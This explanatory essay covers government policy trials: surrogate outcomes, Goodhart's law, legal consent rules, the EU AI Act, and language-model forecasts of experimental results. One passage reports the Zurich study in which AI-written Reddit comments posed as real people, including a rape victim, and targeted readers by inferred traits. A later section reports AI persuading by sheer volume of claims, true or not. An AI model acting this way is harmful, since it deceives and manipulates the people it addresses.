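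Chetty and colleagues accept that one company's clients may not represent the country. They check each series against official surveys and adjust it when it diverges, for instance because a payroll firm has gained or lost clients. If they corrected the national series but not each state's, the national and state figures would diverge in this way. An official who had used the state series to judge a Florida jobs policy might then have measured the payroll firm's gain or loss of clients there instead of the change in employment.

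### Estimating what the records do not contain

Live records often don't contain what officials care about, so a model has to estimate it. In 2020, the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to the rural poor, but it had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it use satellite images and phone records instead, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

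The government chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, using estimates of wealth that other researchers had made from satellite images. The team then surveyed 8,915 phone users in those cantons about their homes and possessions, and obtained their phone histories from the two mobile operators. It trained an algorithm to predict how poor each user was from about a thousand features of their phone history, such as night-time calls, mobile payments and the places they called from. The algorithm could then score every other subscriber. The budget covered 29 per cent of the people who registered, so the government paid those predicted to be poorest.

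Aiken and colleagues estimated how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed. The phone model missed 53 per cent. Choosing whole districts by average wealth would have missed 61 or 67 per cent, depending on the size of the district. The government's first rule in the capital, which favoured people in informal occupations, would have missed 78 per cent, more than a random draw would have. These figures are approximate because the researchers could not measure consumption by phone. They instead estimated poverty with a formula based on household characteristics, which captures about half of the variation in consumption.

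In a simulation of a national programme, for which consumption data were available, the phone model missed 50 per cent of the people it was meant to reach. Simply paying farm workers would have missed 48 per cent, and using a good household register, which Togo lacked, would have missed 37 per cent. The phone model was therefore a good emergency substitute, useful mainly where everyone is rather poor and occupation and address are weak guides to who is poorest.

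The figures also leave out people with no phone. People who never appear in the records cannot receive the policy or be counted in its results. In a 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of men in rural areas owned a phone, but only 33 per cent of women there did. Only about 40 per cent of eligible voters tried to register, and a successful registration took four attempts on average.

When Aiken and colleagues used a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, the share of chosen people who were poor also fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which cancelled most of the gain over choosing by district. Some of that loss may have come from differences between the surveys, since the older one covered the whole country, took place in person and came before the pandemic. But turnover in phone numbers was one cause, as 21 per cent of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

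Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. It was faster than the official reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran about two weeks behind. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by luck or because they rise every winter, so the engineers threw out searches about high-school basketball. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu, which struck outside the usual season. A model can also go wrong because the company that supplies the data changes its product.

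Google revised the model, and from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 weeks out of 108. In early 2013 it predicted more than twice the official proportion of visits. Lazer and colleagues suspect changes to the search engine. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it announced that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. A simple projection from the late official reports had an average error about a third smaller than Google's, and combining the two sources cut Google's error by half. A government that uses a fast estimate in a trial should keep paying for the slow, reliable measure so that it can correct the fast one.

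The Togo model has a further limit as an outcome measure. It was trained to tell poor people from less poor people at one moment, and nobody tested whether it could detect a change in one person's poverty after a payment. If someone used the payment to buy phone credit, the model would rate them as richer even if their family ate no better.

### Predicting slow results from quick ones

The results that matter most, such as lasting work, good health and adult earnings, come too late to guide a live trial. Officials therefore use a proxy outcome, a quickly measured result that stands in for the slow one. Doctors do this when they judge a cancer drug by the size of the tumour instead of waiting to see who survives. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for combining several early results into one proxy. It works as follows, here with invented numbers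 for a trial of help for jobseekers:

1. Take records of people who passed through the system years ago, and fit a formula that predicts their long-run result from their early ones. Suppose that the predicted share of the next nine years that a person spends in work is 15 per cent, plus 20 points if the person had a job after three months, plus 30 points if the person had one after six.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial. A jobseeker who has work at both dates scores 65 per cent. This predicted value is the surrogate index.
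3. Compare the average index of the two groups. If the new version raised the share in work by 10 points after three months and by 5 points after six, its estimated long-run effect is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 points.

Officials can use past records to estimate how much a gain at three months matters compared with a gain at six, rather than guessing. The records don't have to include what help anyone received, so ordinary administrative files are enough.

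Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The key one, surrogacy, is that the policy changes the long-run result only by changing the early results. Let W be the version of the policy a person receives, S their early results, X their background and Y their long-run result. Surrogacy requires Y to be independent of W given S and X. This means that once an official knows a person's background and six-month results, knowing which version they received doesn't improve the forecast. The other assumption, comparability, is that early and long-run results are related in the same way in the old records as in the trial.

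Here is an invented case in which surrogacy fails. A ministry uses the end of a benefit claim within three months as its proxy for lasting work. In past records, 60 per cent of people who stopped claiming within three months went on to a lasting job, against 20 per cent of the others, so each extra exit counts as 0.4 of a job. Coaching raises the share who stop claiming by 5 points because more people find work, which the index converts to a 2-point gain in lasting employment. A second version adds paperwork to every claim and raises exits by 15 points because people give up. The index converts this to a 6-point gain, though no more people have found jobs. An adaptive trial using this index would assign more and more people to the paperwork.

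In general, if a version changes the long-run result by an amount δ through something other than the early results, the true effect is the effect on the index plus δ. For the paperwork, δ is minus 6. Athey and colleagues give the opposite case, in which smaller school classes may raise adult earnings by building habits that test scores do not capture. An index made from test scores would then underestimate the benefit of smaller classes. Researchers cannot estimate δ from a trial's early data, because nobody in the trial has a long-run result yet.

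### The test on California's job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a completed trial of Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian scheme from the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years, or 36 quarters. On average over those quarters, the programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points.

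The team then pretended not to know this. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and fitted the formula on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who among them had been in the programme. They predicted Riverside's nine-year effect from its early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments, and compared the index with a simple reading, which assumes that the average gain so far will last:

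| Quarters of early results used | Simple reading (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was very close to the true value of 6.4, while the simple reading was almost twice as high because the programme's gains were large at first and then faded. The simple reading took more than six years to come within two standard errors of the true value. For earnings, the index was nearly as accurate, at $239 a quarter against a true $249.

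The estimate was accurate even though one of the assumptions behind it failed. With six quarters of results, surrogacy held up, since among people with the same early results, those in the programme did about as well in the long run as those outside it. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, too large a difference to be chance. The index may still have been right because a shortfall that is the same in the programme and control groups cancels out in the difference between them. The method also depends heavily on surrogacy. Athey and colleagues calculate that without that assumption, the same six quarters are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

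The test conditions were also favourable, because the formula came from sites of the same scheme, in the same state and years as the trial. A ministry that starts a trial in 2026 and wants a nine-year forecast must base its formula on people who claimed in 2017 or earlier, and the labour market has changed since then. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library recording which early results have correctly predicted long-run effects for each type of policy, but this test covers only one Californian scheme.

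For an adaptive trial, the top rows of the table matter more than the bottom ones, because an algorithm that updates every few weeks has one or two quarters of results to work with. At that stage the index showed only a sixth or a half of the true effect. The algorithm just has to rank the versions, so this does harm if the index understates some more than others. That can happen because versions work at different speeds. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could get, whereas other counties put more weight on training, which takes time to show results. An algorithm that aims at first-quarter results will tend to favour Riverside's approach. A trial in Jordan ran into trouble because its algorithm aimed at too early an outcome. If the main effect takes a year to appear, officials do better to keep the shares fixed and wait.

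### When the measure becomes the target

A proxy that predicted well in old records can stop predicting once people have a reason to change it. Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more a government bases decisions on a number, the more pressure there will be to corrupt that number. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary targets, and people now call it Goodhart's law.

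Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US federal government rewarded local training agencies for meeting standards that included the share of trainees in work on the day the agency closed their files. The agencies had some choice over that day, and the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that they promptly closed the files of trainees who had jobs and kept the others open in the hope that those trainees would find work. This raised the measured employment rate without improving anyone's training. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith compared the short-run measures with the results of a randomised trial of the same programme and found that the measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-run effects.

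The people who receive a policy can manipulate the data too, as can those who run it. For Togo, Aiken and colleagues tested a simple method that ranked people by how little they spent on calls and texts. It was much less accurate than the full model, and they warned that people could game it if the government used it repeatedly. Anyone who learned the rule could qualify by making fewer calls for a few months. A score based on a thousand features is harder to manipulate, but also harder to explain to people who don't qualify.

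An adaptive trial makes a proxy less reliable, even if everyone involved is honest, because the algorithm selects whichever version moves the proxy most. Among ten versions, the winner is likely to move the proxy for reasons unrelated to the real goal, as the extra paperwork did. The more versions officials try, the more likely it is that one of them will do this.

Officials can make this less likely by tracking a second measure that the same trick would not affect. The paperwork would raise the number of closed claims but not the employment shown in payroll records, so a rule that drops any version whose two measures disagree would have caught it within months. Officials can also assign a tenth of claimants to the versions in equal, fixed shares throughout the trial, and follow them until the slow result arrives. This costs little because the payroll records come in anyway, and it lets the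 ministry check whether its proxy ranked the versions correctly before using it again.

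## Getting legal authority and public consent for a trial

Once officials know what they want to measure, they need permission to treat people differently. Companies rarely worry about this before an A/B test, because a customer who dislikes a website's new checkout can shop elsewhere. Jobseekers can't claim unemployment benefit elsewhere, so most people in a government trial did not choose to be in it and cannot leave. Governments are also supposed to treat like cases alike. Two claimants with the same rent and number of children normally have a right to the same payment, but a trial may randomly assign them different amounts. A bad benefit rule can also do much more harm than a bad checkout page, because it can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

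Some people have particular reasons to distrust a government that experiments. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. The scandal led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, and the American rules on consent to research grew out of that law. The ODI, a British institute that works on data policy, warns that the word "experiment" can sound like progress to some people and like exploitation to those whose communities have been experimented on.

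Refusing to run trials does not solve the problem, however, because governments routinely impose untested policies on people. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see risk in a test of two policies but none in a powerful person's decision to give everyone the first. If Britain had replaced fortnightly signing-on with telephone calls without a trial, for example, jobseekers across the country would have taken longer to find work, and nobody would have known why. In a 2019 lecture, Meyer argued that organisations with captive audiences, including governments, often have a duty to experiment.

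Her argument is strong when the untested policy would otherwise go to everyone, but weaker when the alternative is to change nothing. A trial also differs politically from a full rollout, because a minister who makes every claimant worse off will hear from them, while a few thousand people scattered through a trial may not know that anyone else is affected.

### When a lottery is fair

The usual defence of random assignment is that if nobody knows whether version A or version B is better, an official who assigns people by lot gives each of them the same chance of the better one and knowingly harms no one. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise. Medicine treats it as essential for recruiting patients to a trial, as Memon, Asif and colleagues (2023) note in *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials*.

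Reminder letters and meeting timetables pass this test easily. A payment of €100 a month to families who are short of food is a harder case. Officials may not know whether it will reduce the hours parents work, or whether the state could spend the money better, but nobody doubts that a hungry family is better off with €100 than without it. Officials' uncertainty about the policy's value to the government gives the family no reason to accept going without the money.

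Scarcity can also justify a lottery. If the budget covers 1,000 families and 2,000 are in equal need, half will go without whatever officials do, and a lottery favours nobody. This defence works only if the money is really limited, which is partly the government's own choice, and if the families' needs are equal. Where officials can see that some families are worse off, they should pay those first and draw lots among the rest. Togo's phone model was probably too inaccurate to distinguish people just above its cut-off from those just below, so a lottery among them would have been no less fair than the ranking and would have created a control group.

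A government can make the inequality temporary by phasing the payment in by random order, but a payment that starts in September does little to help a family evicted in March. For urgent benefits, a government does better to keep paying everyone what the law already guarantees and test additions to it or different ways of delivering it.

A government that wants to test a cut can't follow that rule. It can argue, as Meyer does, that trying the cut on a tenth of claimants harms fewer people than imposing it on all of them, but that argument is honest only if ministers would otherwise have made the cut for everyone.

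Officials can defend giving people different versions of a policy while they don't know which is better. Live data shorten that period, because officials may know within weeks that one version is worse. They should therefore write down before the trial how much evidence would make them withdraw a version.

### Laws that permit experiments

Since 2003, Article 37-1 of the French constitution has allowed laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. The Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation, ruled in 2004 that Parliament may use the clause to depart from equality before the law, as long as it defines the experiment's purpose and conditions precisely enough and could later extend the policy to everyone.

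The clause permits a trial without requiring anyone to wait for the results. In 2007 Parliament let *départements*, the French counties, try out an income supplement called the *revenu de solidarité active*, which allowed people on minimum income to keep part of their benefit when they found work. The trial was to last three years, and an independent committee was comparing the test areas with similar ones. But Parliament extended the supplement to the whole of mainland France in December 2008, little more than a year after the trial began.

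In the United States, the federal Common Rule normally requires researchers to obtain informed consent. The rule exempts projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves in order to study public benefit or service programmes. The exemption covers changes to the programmes, to the procedures for claiming, and to the "methods or levels of payment". Since 2019, the agency has had to list each project on a public website before it starts.

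Even when a trial is exempt from consent rules, an agency needs separate legal authority to change a benefit. One source is Section 1115 of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary waive the rules of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, for an experiment likely to promote the programme's objectives. In 2018 the federal government used it to let Arkansas require some adults on Medicaid to work. More than 18,000 people lost their insurance within months. A federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019 because the secretary had not properly considered how it would affect coverage. Although the waiver was meant for an experiment, Arkansas applied the rule to whole age groups and did not draw a control group by lot, which made the rule's effects harder to measure.

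Other countries authorise random selection in ordinary legislation. Britain's Welfare Reform Act 2012 gives ministers a standing power to pilot changes to Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, for up to three years, and lets them choose the participants by sampling. Finland passed a special law for its basic income trial of 2017–18, which paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people drawn at random, who could not decline to take part. A special law lets legislators debate who will be treated differently and for how long, but passing one takes too long for a trial of something as minor as a reminder letter.

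Officials also need legal authority to use people's records. Under European data protection law, a public body usually gets this authority from the tasks the law assigns it. Consent is a poor basis because it must be freely given, and a claimant who depends on an office for income can't easily refuse.

### Testing AI systems on the public in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about consent, but it regulates AI systems, not policies, so it does not cover a trial that assigns people one of two letters with an ordinary random-number generator. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. A rule that decides who gets a larger payment may well be high-risk, but an adaptive rule that only chooses between two reminder letters probably is not, even if a court counted it as an AI system.

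Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that public authorities count as providers if they develop such a system or have someone develop it for them. The Act leaves most research and testing before launch unregulated, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A ministry that wants to try out a high-risk system on actual claimants has two routes. It can join a regulatory sandbox, a testing environment that a national authority supervises, or it can work alone under Article 60. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* gives the current conditions, of which these matter most to a policy trial:

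- The ministry must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the ministry may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test may last six months at most, and the ministry may extend it once by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and they may ask for the permanent deletion of their data.
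- Officials must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

Article 61, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the ministry to date and document the consent, give the person a copy, and explain how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Police forces may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on anyone in it.

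These protections are reasonable, but each can weaken the evidence. Volunteers may differ from the people who would get the system later. Twelve months is too short to measure lasting employment, so a ministry would need a proxy outcome. Deleting the records of people who withdraw can bias the comparison. Suppose that 1,000 people are on each of two versions, and that 400 in each group find work. If 100 people who dislike the second version and haven't found work withdraw, the remaining data will show a success rate of 44 per cent (400 out of 900) for that version and 40 per cent for the first, so the version that drove people away will look better. Officials can catch this by counting the withdrawals from each version, which requires no personal data, and by checking what the result would be if nobody who withdrew had found work.

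An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed little for benefit offices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it extended Article 60 to AI in various products under EU safety law, gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open at least one national sandbox, and postponed the duties on high-risk systems in permanent use.

### What people object to

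Even a lawful trial can cause a scandal, and researchers disagree about why people object. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 online studies with 5,873 Americans. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. Some participants read that he has the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, others that he puts it on posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. Participants rated the appropriateness of the badges at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, the posters at 4.35 and the experiment at 2.74.

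The team found smaller gaps in six of seven further scenarios, including recruiting health workers and relieving extreme poverty. The seventh, on basic income, was the closest to a large government benefit and showed no significant gap. Consent seems to be part of the explanation. Across four experiments, 18 per cent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people in it. Fewer than 1 per cent made that complaint about a policy for everyone, although nobody had asked the people it affected either.

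In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that much of the apparent dislike of tests that Meyer and colleagues found comes from adding together people's objections to each option. They imagine a dessert made with either dairy or peanuts, where 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent of people, but a test of both is unacceptable to 60 per cent. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one option, so they could not tell whether people disliked tests or disliked something in the test.

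The published figures are consistent with this explanation. In the poverty scenario, 24 per cent objected to one policy, 11 per cent to the other and 35 per cent to the test. In the other six scenarios, fewer people objected to the test than to the two policies combined. Some people dislike both policies, so the combined figure is an upper limit on the share who dislike at least one. To allow for this overlap, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario, and used their answers to estimate how each original participant would have rated the policy they liked less. The average estimate was 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiments, so the aversion disappeared. They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario or one about blood-pressure drugs, which they thought were badly designed. A hospital director who knows two ways to prevent deaths but gives each patient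 only one, for no stated reason, is objectionable whether or not he is running an experiment.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) showed each person two policies and a test comparing them. The study had 1,955 participants and five scenarios, three of which the critics had preferred. In four of the five, people on average rated the test below whichever policy they personally liked less. About a quarter objected to the test but to neither policy. Opinion was split, however, with 44 per cent ranking the test worst and 37 per cent ranking it best across the scenarios. In the scenario about drugs at a walk-in clinic, 59 per cent ranked it best.

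Later work has not settled how widely experiment aversion applies. In 2023 Nina Mazar and two colleagues reproduced the original effect but got mixed results from six altered versions, and concluded that the effect does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered versions differed from the original in so many ways that nobody could tell which change mattered.

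All these studies asked about hypothetical decisions, most of them by companies or hospitals. Better evidence about governments comes from the Netherlands. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of voters and found strong support for policy experiments, especially among people without a firm opinion on the policy. The researchers also found that Dutch politicians changed the views they expressed to match what they were told voters thought. Politicians who expect a backlash may therefore avoid trials that most of their voters would accept. Officials can reduce the risk of a backlash by leaving out any version of the policy that people would object to on its own, and by explaining that without a trial they would be guessing.

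### Two experiments without informed consent

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The study provoked a huge outcry, although its effect on any one person was tiny.

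The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data-use policy as informed consent, but the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one co-author worked, decided that its ethics board need not review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and any way to opt out. Dietvorst and colleagues would say that users objected to the manipulation of their moods and would have objected just as much if Facebook had done it to everyone. That is plausible, but somebody always selects what appears in a news feed, and users learned how much the selection could matter only because of the experiment.

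Ethics boards can approve tests on social media without participants' consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a trial of vaccination adverts on Meta's platforms in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin allowed the trial without consent because the researchers saw only totals, not data on individuals. Seeing only totals protects people's privacy but does not address whether the adverts influenced them fairly.

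In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. In a draft, they reported that the comments changed minds at three to six times the human rate.

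The forum banned AI-generated comments unless the poster disclosed them. When the researchers told its moderators about the project in spring 2025, the moderators complained and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers had also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. An adaptive trial changes by design, so officials seeking approval for one need to specify in advance which changes the algorithm may make, and return to the committee for any others.

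### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A trial of messages usually aims to increase take-up, the share of people who claim a benefit, book a vaccination or join a programme. Someone who joins because of a false promise raises take-up as much as someone who joins because the programme suits them. A reasonable test of manipulation is whether the message would still work if readers knew how it worked and who had sent it. A reminder that a claim is about to expire passes this test, but a warning of an invented deadline fails it, even if the benefit would help the reader.

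AI makes this more pressing because it is now better at persuasion than people who do it for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them.

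Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the team limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when the AI was wrong, as the share of its claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt it had made things up.

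If an AI writes the versions in an adaptive trial that aims to increase take-up, the trial would tend to favour whichever version made the most claims, true or not, and public complaints would not correct this. Officials therefore have to check every statement before a version enters the trial. If an AI talks to people directly, officials can restrict it to facts that staff have approved and limit the length of its replies.

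Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation. But people who sign up for a programme stay signed up after their enthusiasm fades. A ministry can allow for this by letting people cancel easily and counting each cancellation against the version that recruited the person.

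The participants were paid volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so a single letter would probably have a much smaller effect. The law sets only a low standard for such messages. The AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques if they distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm, and Article 60 does not exempt tests from the ban. But a misleading message that persuades someone to take a useless training course might not cause enough harm to fall under it.

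## Using AI to predict results before anyone is treated

A ministry with legal authority to run a trial still has a limited number of people to include, and each extra version of a policy needs thousands of them. Forecasts can help officials drop the weakest versions before the trial, so that the strong ones get enough people. Officials have always done this informally, by picking the letters they like best. AI offers three more systematic ways to do it: asking a language model for a forecast, simulating individual people, and simulating a whole economy.

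### What an imperfect forecast is worth

Suppose a tax office has drafted 20 new reminder letters. As in the earlier example, 17.5 per cent of people respond to the current letter, and detecting a gain of 1.4 percentage points takes about 11,800 people per version. Testing all 20 against the current letter would take 247,800 people. If the office uses a forecast to choose the five most promising letters, testing those against the current letter would take 70,800.

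The danger is that the forecast throws away the best letter. How often that happens depends on the correlation between the forecast gains and the true ones, which is 0 for a worthless forecast and 1 for a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, the approximate chances are:

| Correlation of forecast with truth | Best letter lost if the office tests 5 | Best letter lost if the office tests 10 |
|---|---|---|
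| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 7% | under 1% |
| People needed | 70,800 | 129,800 |

The forecast has a 38 per cent chance of excluding the best letter, but the second- or third-best is usually almost as good. Suppose the letters' true gains average 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 would then gain about 3.3 points on average, compared with about 3.1 for the best of the five selected using the forecast and about 2.6 for the best of five chosen at random. If the trial finds the best letter among those it tests, the office loses about 0.2 points by making the trial 70 per cent smaller. A mediocre forecast is therefore worth having, provided its correlation with the true gains is well above zero.

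### Asking a language model for the result

The best-known early test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American and the text of one version of an experiment, and asked how that person would answer the survey question that followed. They repeated this for many imaginary people and each version, then used the differences between the versions' average answers as the predicted effects. Across 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

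Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4 forecast the results of one large study about as well as 119 experts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

For the tax office, a correlation of 0.85 is probably too optimistic. It covers 70 different experiments, and it is easier to tell a strong intervention from a weak one than to tell which of two letters works better. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, are closer to the tax office's situation. *Large language models can predict results*, the version of the Hewitt study that *Nature* published in 2026, covers 15 megastudies, up from nine in the working paper. The correlations for these megastudies were lower, about the same as those of pooled expert forecasts.

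The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 also overestimated effects, predicting them to be around twice their real size. An office that used such a forecast to plan its trial would recruit only about a quarter of the people it needed. Bickley also reports that averaging the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so a ministry should still ask its own staff for forecasts.

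A model's training data may also include the results it is supposed to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers, which a model is likely to have seen in training. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this with unpublished studies and found a correlation of 0.90 between predicted and actual effects. Those were still survey experiments, in which people read a text and give an opinion, whereas a ministry usually wants to know what people will do.

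In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) ran the most careful test so far on new results. She took plans that economists had registered before running their studies, almost all randomised trials, and kept those whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Models with no internet access then forecast each effect from the plan alone. To compare different outcomes, she measured every effect in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of an outcome across people.

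The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers published since May. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for guessing the average effect of the other papers. Its mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. It exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 had, with real effects rising by about 0.86 SD for every 1 SD it forecast.

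These errors are small, but so are the effects of letters. When 17.5 per cent of people respond, one SD is 38 percentage points, so a median error of 0.053 SD is 2 points, more than the 1.4 that the office hopes to gain. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasts, because Vivalt's sample includes much stronger interventions than letters, and her errors include the chance variation in the real results. Still, the office can't use forecasts with errors of this size to determine whether a particular letter works. They can help it rank the letters if the errors are similar for all of them.

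Vivalt also asked the models for a range around each forecast that should contain the real result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The ranges are useful for choosing which versions to test, because a letter with a modest average forecast but a wide range might turn out to be a big success, and the trial will show if it isn't. Ranking the effects by the top of the range instead of the average replaced between 21 and 40 per cent of the effects in the top tenth.

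### A harder test in the field

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can forecast the result of one particular trial, which is closer to the question a ministry would ask. It uses two completed trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, both with administrative records of who was vaccinated. GPT-4o and four smaller open models received each participant's profile and the version of the trial that person got, then estimated the probability that the person was vaccinated.

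Without data from the trial, the models predicted vaccination rates poorly, with errors of up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points. After training on related experiments and surveys, the four open models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 was close, but the trial's results were already public when OpenAI trained it, so they may have been in its training data.

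The team then trained the open models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of each trial. The simulated participants now looked realistic, and most of the predicted vaccination rates were about right. But the predicted effects matched the pilot's, including its chance errors. In Sweden, they were typically off by 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than the 2.3 points from forecasting no effect. In Ghana, the models had largely memorised which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, and this didn't help them predict rates in other villages.

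Differences in models and methods help reconcile the results of Batistoni and colleagues with Vivalt's. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and models with at most 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the ones Vivalt tested, and the oldest model in her sample did clearly worse than the rest. Batistoni and colleagues also asked about one person at a time, whereas Vivalt gave the models a full plan and asked for the effect directly. But they judged each forecast against a single trial, as a ministry has to, while Vivalt's averages hide some large errors. A ministry can reasonably use a current model to rank letters, but should not assume that its forecast for any one letter is right.

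### Copies of real people

Researchers can build a digital twin, a language model instructed to answer as one real person rather than as an invented typical respondent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public set of twins based on more than 2,000 Americans, who answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The model receives a person's answers along with each new question. Companies already sell similar services, and one start-up, Simile, has raised $100 million.

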